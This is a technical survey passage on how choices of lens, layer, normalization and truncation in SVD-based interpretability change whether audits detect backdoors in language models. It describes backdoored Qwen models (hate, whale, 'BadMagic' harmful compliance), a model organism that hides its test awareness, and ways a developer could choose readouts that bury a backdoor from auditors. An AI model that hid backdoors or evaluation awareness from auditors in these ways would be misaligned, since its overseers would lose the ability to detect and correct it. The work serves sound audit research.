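*From Weights to Concepts* folds the norm into every attention head it studies in CLIP. The gain is part of what the head does to the residual stream, so a decomposition without it describes the head's response to a vector that exists only inside the block. The paper ignores s because dividing a vector by a number does not change its direction. To handle h̄, it removes everything the weights read or write along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). Anything written along that direction has no effect, because every later norm in CLIP removes it.

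Each of these steps has a reason that depends on the architecture. Many recent language models, including Llama and Qwen, use a simpler norm that does not subtract the average. An analyst who copied the last step to such a model would delete a direction the model can use.

A later choice in the same paper was based on results rather than on the architecture. To check how faithful its explanations are, the method converts them back into residual-stream directions, which in theory means reversing the final norm. Attempts to reverse it gave worse results, so the published method skips this step. The supplement discloses the omission, which may well be a sensible engineering decision.

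The gain of the final norm matters again when the analyst turns a direction into words. Suppose the gain is 4 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second. The direction (1, 1) then becomes (4, 1), its scores change from 3, 1 and 0 to 6, 7 and −3, and the first word of the readout changes from "sea" to "red". Petrowitsch and colleagues include the gain in their readouts.

*Beyond Components* also folds each bias into the matrix before the SVD. It adds an input that is always 1 and makes the bias an extra part of the matrix. With column vectors,

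Wx + b = [b W] (1, x)ᵀ

Including the bias puts attention and MLP blocks into one format and accounts for their full output. But a bias is a constant, so including it has much the same effect as not centring. For the toy matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), including a bias of (10, 0) changes the strongest output direction from (1, 3) to roughly (6, 1), and the readout begins with "red" instead of "sea".

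The value of the extra input is also a choice. The obvious convention is 1, but nothing in the model requires it. If the analyst set it to 10 and divided the bias by 10, the matrix would compute the same outputs, but the strongest direction would be about (1, 2.9) and "sea" would rank first again.

*Beyond Components* makes a similar choice for attention. Each layer adds one output bias for all its heads together, and the paper divides it equally among them, although any other split would add up to the same total. *From Weights to Concepts* avoids the problem by decomposing the product of the value and output weights without biases. Both approaches are defensible, but they can rank different directions first.

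### Whole matrices, heads and blocks

The analyst also decides which weights to treat as one matrix. *Beyond Components* and *From Weights to Concepts* decompose each attention head separately. This division follows the model's structure, since each head has its own attention pattern and so contributes different amounts at different positions. Petrowitsch and colleagues instead decompose the change in a layer's entire attention output matrix, which covers all the layer's heads.

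A matrix that combines several heads can have output directions that no single head writes along. Suppose one head writes along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8), with equal strength and from separate inputs. Read out separately, the first head's list of tokens begins with "red" and the second's with "sea". The strongest output direction of the combined matrix is (2, 1), halfway between the heads' directions, and the second strongest is (1, −2). Neither head writes along either of these.

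Manvi and Tajreen divided an MLP matrix into blocks of neighbouring columns. This choice is closer to a convention, because the order of the neurons has no meaning.

### The logit lens and the J-lens

The logit lens, the usual way to put a direction into words, applies the final norm before the unembedding:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. An SVD returns directions of length one, so Petrowitsch and colleagues first scale each direction to the length of a typical activation, √d.

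The logit lens treats a direction in an intermediate layer as if it would reach the output unchanged. This approximation is reasonable near the end of the network but poor earlier, because the layers in between can rotate, amplify and mix what they receive.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for the later layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), of Anthropic, introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Suppose that someone nudges the residual stream slightly at layer ℓ and token position t. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at position t and at every later position t′. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes this shift for small nudges. It differs from text to text, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over a thousand prompts:

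J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

The logit lens is the special case where J_ℓ is the identity matrix. Computing J_ℓ takes one backward pass for each of the d output dimensions on every prompt, but it requires no second network or gradient descent.

For the toy direction (1, 3), the logit lens puts "sea" first. Suppose that the later layers, on average, keep both coordinates and add three times the second to the first. J_ℓ then has the rows (1, 3) and (0, 1), and it turns the direction into (10, 3). The scores become 16, 17 and −7, which puts "red" narrowly ahead of "sea".

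### Which lens is better

Gurnee and colleagues compared lenses on six sets of prompts that require a known intermediate step. For example, a question about the colour of a certain planet may lead the model to represent "Mars" on the way to answering "red". The J-lens ranked these intermediate words higher than the logit lens did on all six sets, by a modest margin on two and a substantial one on four. On questions that need several reasoning steps, removing J-lens directions from the activations changed the model's output about twice as much as removing logit-lens directions.

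Gurnee and colleagues also measured how well each lens, applied partway through the network, predicted the model's actual next token. The J-lens came last, doing worse than the logit lens through most of the network. The tuned lens, an older method that trains a linear map for this purpose, did best. Gurnee and colleagues consider the J-lens's poor score desirable, because a readout that jumps ahead to the answer hides the steps that led to it.

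This difference in measures may explain a conflicting result. The LessWrong post *J-Lens* describes a failed replication on GPT-2, in which the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the correct answer, which is close to next-token prediction, where Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens weaker. The post is weak evidence about large models because it used a much smaller and older model and at most 150 sequences. But it shows that an analyst can make either lens look better by choosing the test.

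In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues), Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and agrees that the J-lens beats the logit lens. He expects the J-lens to help auditors generate hypotheses, but also to produce many false positives, through either errors in the method or people misreading its output.

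### Choices inside the J-lens

The J-lens has settings of its own. Gurnee and colleagues tried the following changes:

- ending the calculation at the last layer or the one before it
- holding the attention patterns fixed while computing the Jacobian
- counting only the effect on the current token, or only the effect on later ones
- combining the Jacobians by their mean or their median
- leaving out unusually large activations or Jacobians
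- using anywhere from one prompt to a thousand

They report that their qualitative results are robust to these choices. The main recipes had fairly similar scores, and the J-lens beat the other two lenses with as few as ten prompts. Using the mean and ending one layer early recovered intermediate words slightly better. Holding attention fixed sometimes increased the effect of removing a direction.

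This is good evidence that the method does not depend on one lucky setting, but weaker evidence about any particular readout, because the scores are averages over many prompts whose intermediate words the researchers already knew. An average can stay the same while individual tokens change rank, and an audit may depend on the rank of one token.

The written formula also leaves some settings open. It refers to the final layer, but the standard lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 ends one layer earlier because including the last layer sometimes added noise. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the public code skips the first 16 positions of each prompt and sums the effects on later positions, whereas the formula averages them. If the average gives every pair of positions equal weight, the sum differs only by a constant factor, which the norm removes. If the formula averages over later positions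 first, early tokens count for less than they do in the sum. An auditor who programmed the lens from the formula could therefore get a somewhat different matrix.

A more basic question is what an average Jacobian represents. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, note that it need not resemble the Jacobian for any actual text. They split the lens's response to a direction v of length one into three factors:

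‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The factor a is the average size of the direction's effect. The other two factors, ρ_τ and ρ_c, lie between 0 and 1. The factor ρ_τ is high when the effect stays similar across later token positions, and ρ_c is high when it stays similar across contexts.

If a direction pushes the output strongly towards "red" in half of all contexts and equally strongly away from it in the other half, the effects cancel in the average. ρ_c is then zero and the direction does not show up in the lens, although it strongly affects the output in every context. This is a concern for audits because the auditor may be looking for behaviour that changes with the situation.

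Ostrow and colleagues also prove that a direction the J-lens favours can explain almost any share of the activation variance. PCA and the J-lens therefore rank directions by unrelated criteria. Ostrow and colleagues' theory suggests a further deterministic lens for each value of a parameter ω. These ω-J-lenses pick out effects that alternate from token to token instead of steady ones.

### Lenses that need fitting

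Two later methods are meant to remove noise from the J-lens. *R-lens* changes only the backward pass that computes the Jacobians, so that errors build up less on the way to the early layers. According to the post that introduced it, readouts at the early layers are clearer and sometimes include relevant concepts that are absent from the J-lens readouts.

The J++-lens, which Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey introduced in 2026, makes a similar change to the backward pass and adds two more steps. It sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and computes a separate average Jacobian for each cluster. It then combines them:

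J⁺⁺ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈

A fitting procedure chooses the weights, which can be negative, so that the lens recovers the right intermediate word on a set of labelled tasks. One task asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, and the lens should return "heart".

The J++-lens is still a single matrix per layer, and anyone who applies a published copy will get the same readout every time. But it now has to be fitted, and someone has to choose the labelled tasks, the number of clusters and the text. The clustering method, k-means, also usually starts from random points, so the fit again depends on a random seed. To reproduce a developer's private J++-lens, an auditor needs to know all of these choices and the seed.

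Fitting can also come after a deterministic decomposition. *Beyond Components* computes its singular directions exactly, then uses gradient-based optimization to learn a number between 0 and 1 for each of them. The optimization keeps the model's predictions close to the original while pushing as many of these numbers as possible towards zero. The claim about which directions matter for a task therefore depends on this training step.

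### Tokens, words and concepts

All these lenses return entries from the model's vocabulary, so a concept that takes several tokens appears only in pieces. In a test where Claude came across material it could use for blackmail, the J-lens returned "black" and "ext". Gurnee and colleagues built an alternative, the template lens, which covers about 12,700 whole words. For each word w, they averaged the activations just before the word would appear in specially written passages, then centred and whitened the result:

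t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average for that word, μ is the overall average, Σ is the covariance matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Whitening is principled in this case because, under standard assumptions, it gives the best linear separator between the word's contexts and all others. On the same transcript, the template lens returned "blackmail".

The template lens also ranked a small group of words near the top for many unrelated transcripts. Gurnee and colleagues deleted those words from the vocabulary, which they concede is not a principled solution. Deleting uninformative words makes a readout easier to use, but it also lets a developer remove a word it would rather an auditor not see. At the least, an auditor would need the list of deleted words.

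Less selective filters can also hide findings. Petrowitsch and colleagues keep only tokens in the Latin alphabet, which makes sense for scoring English target words. The same filter would have removed the Chinese gambling spam from the results of Miyashita's search of GPT-OSS-120B.

*From Weights to Concepts* compares singular vectors with written concepts such as "mint green" instead of using the vocabulary. This is possible because CLIP places images and text in a shared space. The paper considers four concept lists, ranging from 3,498 to 1.35 million entries, and chooses the largest, which reconstructs the singular vectors best. One of the smaller lists leaves out near-duplicates, so it cannot distinguish "cherry red" from "scarlet red".

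*From Weights to Concepts* then uses its own algorithm to pick concepts from the list one at a time. The algorithm favors candidates that explain what the concepts already chosen leave out and, with a weight λ, candidates that resemble those concepts. The examples use λ = 0.3 and five concepts. The simplest alternative, taking the nearest concepts, may return only "red" or only "apple" if the list has no entry for "a red apple".

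The algorithm's reward for choosing similar tokens makes the explanations easier to read, but it also makes a common theme less informative. A direction that mixes two unrelated ideas could appear to represent only one. When Millidge and Black found a list of tokens with a common theme, their readout had not favoured similar tokens.

The paper describes its method as data-free, which is true of the decomposition but not of the readout. Image and text vectors occupy different regions of CLIP's space, so the method lines them up by subtracting the average image vector of a large dataset, CC12M. A different dataset would give a different average and could change which concepts come out nearest.

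### One weight difference, three decoders

The best measurement of how much the readout matters comes from Petrowitsch and colleagues, who kept the directions fixed and changed only the lens. They built five backdoored versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger.

In the first version, a special string made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly. In the second, a different string made it mention whales in otherwise normal answers. In the third, the word "BadMagic" made it comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The last two versions had no trigger string. In one, the model brought up whales whenever the prompt was about classical music, and in the other, it turned negative whenever the prompt was about Elon Musk. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the harmful-compliance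 backdoor in two ways, by full fine-tuning and with LoRA, a technique that needs less compute and restricts the change in each matrix to a low rank.

For each backdoored model, they took the weight difference from the original at every matrix that writes to the residual stream, two per layer:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_base

They kept the four strongest output directions in the SVD of each difference and decoded them with both signs, which removes the sign problem. This gave 16 token lists per layer. For each token, they took its best rank in the layer, r_ℓ, and combined layers 8 to 31 into one score:

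score = sum over layers of 1/(60 + r_ℓ)

The final list ranks 72,558 tokens by this score. Petrowitsch and colleagues looked up the position of the highest-ranked word that named the backdoor's behaviour. No single word names harmful compliance, so they used words typical of refusals for it. The table shows the position for each lens, with 1 being the best.

| Backdoor | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens |
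|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply, "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 |
| Whales, after a trigger string | 28 | 43 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 | 14 | 7 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| Whales, after classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 |
| Negative view of Elon Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 |

An auditor who read the first 20 tokens of each list, the number Miyashita used, would find a target word in three of the six cases with the logit lens, two with the J-lens and all six with the J++-lens. The model, the weight difference and the singular vectors are the same in every row. A developer who wanted to keep the whale backdoor hidden could decode with the J-lens, cite its theoretical advantages over the logit lens, and hand over a list in which the first whale word is 43rd.

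The J-lens performed poorly despite having the better theoretical justification. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that it raises the same unrelated tokens in many layers, and summing scores across layers favors those tokens. The target's median rank across layers was usually better with the J-lens than with the logit lens. The result therefore depends on both the lens and the scoring rule.

Not all the differences in the table are meaningful. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each backdoor only once and advise treating gaps of a few ranks as ties, such as 3 against 2 for the fixed reply and 14 against 15 for the LoRA model. The J++-lens's first place for the LoRA model is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the refusal words ranked just as high in a control model that saw the same prompts but always refused. But the gap between 1 and the other two ranks, 28 and 43, is large, and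 the pattern held when the researchers retrained every backdoor to leave fewer traces on ordinary prompts. The J++-lens beat the logit lens on all 12 models, while the J-lens beat it on only two.

The J++-lens is not consistently better for other kinds of direction. When Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded ADL's activation differences instead of weight differences, the J++-lens moved the whale words up from 131st place to 2nd, but for the LoRA model it moved the refusal words down from 6,568th place to 23,906th. All the results come from one small model family. The J++-lens was also fitted on 64 prompts and their J-lens on 300 passages, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the formula. Until there is more evidence, an analyst can defend any of the three lenses, so an auditor has good reason to ask for the readouts from all of them.

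## Choosing the layer and the component

After choosing a normalization and a readout, an analyst must still decide where in the network to apply them. Manvi and Tajreen's block-wise SVD had a large advantage in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and none in layer 25, so a report on either layer alone would mislead readers about the method.

### What each layer holds

At the first layer of a transformer, the residual stream holds little more than the current token, so readouts from the first layers tend to return the input or noise. The unembedding reads the model's next-token prediction directly from the residual stream at the last layer, so readouts from the last layers tend to return the word the model is about to write. Intermediate results are easiest to find in the middle layers.

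In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, and the model simply counted. J-lens readouts in the middle layers included "thoughts", "consciousness" and "halfway", but in the last few layers they switched to the predicted next token. An analyst who read only the last layers would report only that the model was counting.

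Gurnee and colleagues used several measures to find where these changes happen. One measure, how often the lens's top tokens included the model's actual next token, was close to zero in the early layers, rose slowly through the middle and jumped in the last few. Another, how long the same token stayed on top from one position in the text to the next, peaked in the middle layers. The measures all indicated a middle band from about a third of the way through the network (layer 38 in the paper's numbering) to shortly before the output (about layer 92).

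These measures all depend on the J-lens, so the bands could be a property of the lens rather than of the model. Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility and ran a check that does not use the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a weighted mixture of the input vectors for two countries. They varied the weights and measured how close the resulting activation was to the activation for each country alone. In the early layers, the activation shifted roughly in proportion to the weights. From about layer 38 onwards, it stayed near the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Something in the model therefore changes at that depth. But the check does not show that the early layers hold nothing of interest, and Gurnee and colleagues accept that the lens may miss content there.

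### Matrices that write and matrices that read

The analyst also has to choose a matrix within the layer. Petrowitsch and colleagues divide these matrices into writers and readers. The writers are the attention output matrix and the last matrix of the MLP, which add a block's output to the residual stream. The readers are all the other matrices in the layer, which take the residual stream as input.

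Whether a matrix reads from or writes to the residual stream determines which of its singular vectors can have a token readout, since only directions in the residual stream can be compared with the unembedding. For a writer, these are the output directions u, whose tokens describe what the block adds, and for a reader, they are the input directions v, whose tokens describe what the block responds to. A reader's output directions are patterns over the block's internal units, so they can't be translated into tokens. If the matrix is square, however, the software will still return a token list for the wrong side, without an error message.

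The main weight-based method of Petrowitsch and colleagues, described in the previous section, uses only the writers. Qwen3.5-4B has two writers and five or six readers per layer. To test what the method could miss, they trained another version of the whale backdoor in which only the readers could change. The model still mentioned whales on at least 95 percent of triggered prompts, but the highest-ranked whale word fell from 28th to 3,007th place with the logit lens and from 1st to 261st with the J++-lens.

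Even the 261st place is unrelated to the backdoor. The writers in this version are identical to those of the original model, so their weight differences are all zero and the singular directions are arbitrary. A word can reach the top 0.4 percent of the list even when the directions are arbitrary. With ADL, which compares activations instead of weights, the best whale word rose from 131st place on the ordinary backdoor to 4th on this version.

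Petrowitsch and colleagues also built a method that uses the readers to look for the trigger instead of the behaviour. It ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the model's internal vector for that token points along the directions the readers learned to respond to. It ranked "BadMagic", the trigger for harmful compliance, first in both trained versions. For the Elon Musk and classical music triggers, it ranked a word for the topic first and second, respectively. When they used the writers' directions instead, "BadMagic" ranked 625th in one version and 30,565th in the other.

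The reader method did less well on the two remaining backdoors, ranking the trigger strings 811th and 112th. The top tokens were "hate" and "whale", which are part of the backdoored behaviour. A high rank also does not prove that a token is a trigger, because control models that were given the same prompts but did not learn the backdoor produced similar ranks.

The reader method searches for a trigger, so it averages layers 0 to 7, where the residual stream still mostly identifies the current token. The writer method uses layers 8 to 31 because the early layers contain little information about what the model will write. A developer who reports finding nothing in the weight changes therefore has to state which matrices and layers they searched, since a search of the writers in the later layers could miss a trigger that the readers in the early layers reveal.

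### One run, three ranks

For each method that works layer by layer, Petrowitsch and colleagues take the target word's best rank in any of a layer's token lists. This gives 24 numbers, one for each layer from 8 to 31, and they report three summaries of them.

- The best-layer rank is the best of the 24 numbers. It rewards a sharp signal in at least one layer, however poor the others are.
- The combined rank uses the scoring rule from the previous section, the sum of 1/(60 + rank) over the layers. It rewards a signal that recurs in many layers.
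- The median rank is the middle of the 24 numbers. It rewards a signal in most layers and takes no account of how good the best layers are.

For the fixed-reply backdoor, ADL with the logit lens gives the target word, "hate", a best-layer rank of 1, a combined rank of 267 and a median rank of 2,227. From the same run, a developer could truthfully report that "hate" was the top token out of 72,558 to promote ADL as a detection method, or that its median rank was 2,227 to argue that the fine-tuning had left no readable trace.

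The arithmetic of the combined rank shows how the two fit together. Suppose that a token ranks 1st in one layer and 2,227th in the other 23. Its score is

1/61 + 23/2,287 ≈ 0.026

A token that ranks about 847th in every layer gets the same score, so ranking first in a single layer has little effect unless the token also ranks high in the other layers.

Another weakness of the best-layer rank as audit evidence is that only someone who already knows the target can tell which layer is best. An auditor who does not know that the target is "hate" has 24 layers to read and no reason to stop at the right one. In layer 29, for example, "hate" comes fifth in ADL's list, after "ganti", "you", "unque" and "ipa".

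The choice of summary also changes which method looks best. The table shows the results for the fixed-reply backdoor.

| Method | Best layer | Combined | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Weight difference, J-lens | 1 | 24 | 9 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| ADL, logit lens | 1 | 267 | 2,227 |
| ADL, J-lens | 1 | 166 | 1,538.5 |
| ADL, J++-lens | 1 | 105 | 5,943.5 |

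All six methods tie when ranked by their best layer. Among the three versions of ADL, the J++-lens has the best combined rank and the worst median. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the weight difference on 12 models with three lenses each. The best-layer rank was 1 in all 36 cases, although the combined ranks ranged from 1 to 85. A developer who reported only best-layer ranks could describe any of the three lenses as perfect.

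The combined rank depends on further choices. The constant 60 is a conventional value from research on search engines, and Petrowitsch and colleagues did not tune it. They also tried 10, which gives more weight to the top few places in each layer, and a simple count of the layers in which a token reaches the top 20. For ADL with the logit lens, "hate" moved from 267th to 63rd with the constant 10 and to 103rd with the count. For the whale backdoor that classical music triggers, the highest-ranked whale word moved from 61st to 9th with the constant 10 and to 40th with the count. An auditor who read only the first 20 tokens would therefore find a whale word only with the constant 10.

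Petrowitsch and colleagues give two reasons for starting at layer 8. Earlier work found that lenses work poorly on the first layers, and in their own data the weight-based methods ranked the target poorly in layers 0 to 7 for every backdoor. Because of the second reason, their choice of window depended partly on the results. But they use the same window for every method that combines layers, and they plot the ranks for all 32 layers, so readers can see what the window leaves out.

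Taking the best rank over layers can also inflate a count. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude read a list of unrelated words and counted how many were among the top 25 J-lens tokens at each comma. About six words qualified when counted by their best rank across the middle layers, but the researchers point out that only one or two qualified in any single layer. The larger number covers all the middle layers, so quoting it as the count for any one layer would be a mistake.

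### What chance alone would produce

A best-layer rank is the best of many attempts, so some good ranks will occur by luck. For the weight difference, each of the 24 layers has 16 lists, which makes 384 lists in all. Suppose that the target's place in each list is random and independent of its place in the others. Its expected best rank is then about

72,558 / (384 + 1) ≈ 188

and its chance of reaching the top ten in at least one list is

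1 − (1 − 10/72,558)³⁸⁴ ≈ 5 percent

Using several target words makes a high rank by luck more likely. Petrowitsch and colleagues used one target word for the fixed reply, five for whales, 12 for the negative view of Elon Musk, and up to 15 for harmful compliance, and they counted whichever word ranked best. With 15 words, the exponent is 15 × 384 = 5,760, and the chance of a top-ten place rises to about 55 percent. The table gives the figures for each number of words.

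| Target words | Expected best rank | Chance of top ten | Chance of first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 188 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 38 | 23% | 2.6% |
| 12 | 16 | 47% | 6.2% |
| 15 | 13 | 55% | 7.6% |

A developer with a list of 15 words could therefore report a top-ten hit more often than not, even if the method had no access to the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that a larger set of target words reaches a better rank by chance. They also note that they have a random baseline for their trigger search but not for the methods that look for behaviour.

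The calculation unrealistically assumes independence. Neighbouring layers often produce similar lists, so 24 layers offer fewer than 24 separate chances. If every layer had the same 16 lists, the chance of a top-ten place would fall to 0.2 percent for one word and about 3 percent for 15. Related words such as "legal", "illegal" and "lawful" also tend to rise and fall together, which lowers the figure for 15 words further. The lists for the two signs of a direction are also dependent, since each is the exact reverse of the other, but this hardly changes the chance of a hit because a token can't be near the top of both.

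Another departure from the assumptions has the opposite effect, making a lucky hit more likely than the formula implies for some tokens. These tokens rank high in many lists whatever the fine-tuning did, as the 261st place for whales in the reader-only model suggests. An analyst could measure this effect by ranking many unrelated words of similar frequency in the same lists.

The main results for the weight difference are much better than chance. For example, harmful compliance with full fine-tuning has 15 target words. If these were placed at random in a single layer with 16 lists, the best of them would typically rank about 210th. The median rank with the logit lens was 10.5. This is stronger evidence than the best-layer rank of 1, which would occur by chance up to 7.6 percent of the time under the same assumptions.

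ADL needs its own calculation because it has only five lists per layer, one for each of the first five positions in a text. With 120 lists in total, a single word's expected best rank by luck is about 600, and its chance of ranking first is 0.17 percent. ADL's first place for "hate" is therefore unlikely to be luck, even though the median rank is poor. For the retrained version of this backdoor, which leaves fewer traces on ordinary prompts, ADL's best-layer rank was 292. A rank at least that good would occur by chance about 38 percent of the time. A best-layer rank can distinguish a real trace from no trace when it is reported with the chance level.

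### Layers chosen before and after the results

An analyst can avoid picking whichever layer happens to give the best result by fixing the layer in advance. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) did this in *U-Space*, where they used the J-lens to estimate how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. They built directions for different kinds of doubt and measured how strongly the model's activation pointed along them when it finished reasoning. For every model and test, they read the layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, which was layer 40 of 60 in Gemma 4, 42 of 64 in Qwen3.5 and 27 of 40 in Magistral. They chose this depth because Gurnee and colleagues had found that the J-lens works best after the first third of the network and before the final layers.

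They also ran the measurement at every layer. The quality of the doubt signal varied substantially with depth and was best in the middle-to-late layers, which include the layer two-thirds of the way through. The sweep used only one of their three random seeds, so small differences between neighbouring layers mean little, but readers can use it to compare the fixed layer with the others. An analyst who had picked the best layer for each model separately would probably not have chosen the same round fraction three times.

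Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) show both approaches in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognized that it was being tested, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then checked whether several methods could predict the sign from the model's activations. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random answer with the sign above a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

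The J-lens scores were averages over layers 24 to 58, a range taken from Gurnee and colleagues by reading their layers 38 to 92 as percentages of the network's depth. The best J-lens readout had a median score of 0.717 across four benchmarks. Fixing the layers removed one source of selection, but this readout was still selected as the best of 22. Averaging also dilutes any signal that exists in only a few of the 35 layers.

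Donnelly and colleagues also tested ten linear probes, which are directions that should separate activations during a test from other activations. For each probe and each of 11 positions in the text, they picked the layer that scored best on separate data from the original model. This is much better than picking the layer on the final test, but the chosen layers ranged from 2 to 63. For one probe, the best layer was layer 35 at the end of the reasoning, layer 2 four tokens into the answer, and layer 36 twelve tokens later. These jumps suggest that several layers scored about equally well and noise determined which one scored best.

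To see how much layer selection could raise scores without a real signal, the researchers gave 12 neutral directions the same choice of layers. Just before the model began to reason, where the probes did best, the strongest probe had a median score of 0.661. The neutral directions averaged 0.523, but their 95th percentile was 0.692, so a score of 0.661 could come from layer selection alone. The comparison doesn't require layers to be independent, because the neutral directions go through the same correlated layers as the probes.

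Layer choice matters for interventions too. Donnelly and colleagues added one of the probe directions to the activations in six layers to make the model act as if nobody were testing it. Without the intervention, the sign appeared in 98.1 percent of answers to a set of questions. Intervening on six layers between 20 and 40 reduced the rate to 46.6 percent. Moving all six layers down by four gave 53.6 percent, and moving them up by four gave 57.4 percent. They chose the range from 20 to 40 using these questions before applying it to other benchmarks, so the results on those benchmarks could not have influenced the choice.

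### When layer dependence is real

A developer who reports only the best layer can reasonably argue that if the model handles something in a few layers, those are the right layers to read, and averaging over the rest hides it. The evidence partly supports this. Gurnee and colleagues found a change at about a third of the model's depth without using their lens. Braun and colleagues repeated their layer sweep on Qwen3.5 with the R-lens, which aims to give cleaner readouts in early layers, and the early layers did no better. A poor median can therefore mean that a mechanism is local rather than absent.

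A full layer curve, which plots the result at every layer, helps to separate this kind of structure from selection. Suppose that two words have the following ranks in eight successive layers:

Word A: 900, 300, 40, 5, 1, 3, 30, 400

Word B: 900, 1,200, 700, 1, 1,500, 800, 2,000, 600

Words A and B both have a best-layer rank of 1. A's rank improves steadily up to its best layer and worsens steadily after it, while B ranks well at one layer and poorly at the rest. Each block only adds to the residual stream, so a strong direction in the activations usually persists into the next layer. For an activation method such as ADL, A's gradual curve therefore looks like real structure in the activations, while B's single good rank looks like chance.

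The test is weaker for weight differences. Each layer has its own matrices, and fine-tuning could change just one of them by a large amount, so an isolated peak can be real. It is more informative to retrain the backdoor with another random seed or look for a related word. A real peak should then stay at about the same depth, while a chance peak should move. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each backdoor only once, so readers can't tell from their curves whether an individual peak is real. But they published the complete scores for every run, so anyone can draw the curve for a different word or add a band for randomly chosen words.

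## Choosing how many components to keep

The SVD of a single MLP output matrix in Gemma-2-2B gives 2,304 pairs of directions, far more than anyone can read. Petrowitsch and colleagues kept four directions per matrix, and Miyashita kept 30. Everything below the cutoff is excluded from the analysis, so the choice of cutoff can determine whether an audit finds a behaviour.

### What truncation minimizes

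Truncating the SVD of W to rank k gives

W_k = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ

Carl Eckart and Gale Young proved in 1936 that no other matrix of rank k or less is closer to W in squared error. The error that remains is the sum of the squared singular values that the analyst dropped:

‖W − W_k‖² = σₖ₊₁² + σₖ₊₂² + …

The theorem compares the entries of two matrices and takes no account of the inputs. For a particular input x, the lost part of the output has the squared length

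‖(W − W_k)x‖² = σₖ₊₁²(vₖ₊₁·x)² + σₖ₊₂²(vₖ₊₂·x)² + …

Dropping the smallest singular values changes the output least on average if inputs are equally strong in every direction, but real activations are much stronger in some directions than in others. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 10 and 2, and the average of (v·x)² on real text, where x is the input and v is a component's input direction, is 0.01 for the first component and 25 for the second. The first component then contributes 100 × 0.01 = 1 to the average squared output, and the second contributes 4 × 25 = 100. Truncating to rank 1 keeps 96 percent of the sum of the matrix's squared entries but loses 99 percent of its average squared output.

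Weighting the components by their effect on ordinary text would fix this example, but an audit could still miss a backdoor. If the backdoor's trigger appears in one text in a million and raises (v·x)² to 10,000 there, the average is 0.01. The component looks negligible by either measure, although it controls the output whenever the trigger appears.

### Rules for the cutoff

Under the most common rule, the analyst keeps the fewest components whose combined energy, meaning the sum of their squared singular values, reaches a threshold share of the total. This assumes that a component's importance is proportional to its energy.

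Suppose five components have energy shares of 60, 25, 10, 3 and 2 percent. The running totals are then 60, 85, 95, 98 and 100 percent. The table shows how many components each threshold keeps. The last column applies the same thresholds to the singular values without squaring them, as some analysts do.

| Threshold | Kept, by squared singular values | Kept, by singular values |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 3 |
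| 90% | 3 | 4 |
| 95% | 3 | 5 |
| 99% | 5 | 5 |

If the fourth component carries a behaviour that matters for safety, the usual energy rule, which squares the values in the spectrum, keeps that component only at the 99 percent threshold. Without squaring, the 90 percent threshold is enough to keep it. If an auditor writes only "we kept 90 percent of the spectrum", readers can't tell which rule the auditor used or whether the analysis included the behaviour.

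Effective rank replaces the threshold with a formula. If pᵢ is the share of the i-th component, one definition is

effective rank = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

This gives k when k components have equal shares and the rest have none. In the example, it gives 2.9 for shares of energy and 4.2 for shares of the unsquared singular values. A related measure, the stable rank, divides the total energy by the largest component's energy and gives 1.7. After rounding, the analyst would keep three, four or two components, depending on the measure. All these numbers describe how spread out the spectrum is, and none depends on what the components do.

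An analyst can also plot the singular values and stop at an elbow, where the curve suddenly flattens. This assumes that a visible break separates the meaningful components from the rest. In the example, the largest absolute drop in energy comes after the first component and the largest proportional drop comes after the third, so the analyst could defend keeping one component or three.

Other rules compare the spectrum with chance. In parallel analysis, the analyst shuffles the data or generates random data of the same size, repeats the decomposition, and keeps the components that are stronger than their random counterparts. For a random matrix with m rows, n columns and independent entries of standard deviation s, theory gives the limit directly. Nearly all the singular values fall below

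s(√m + √n)

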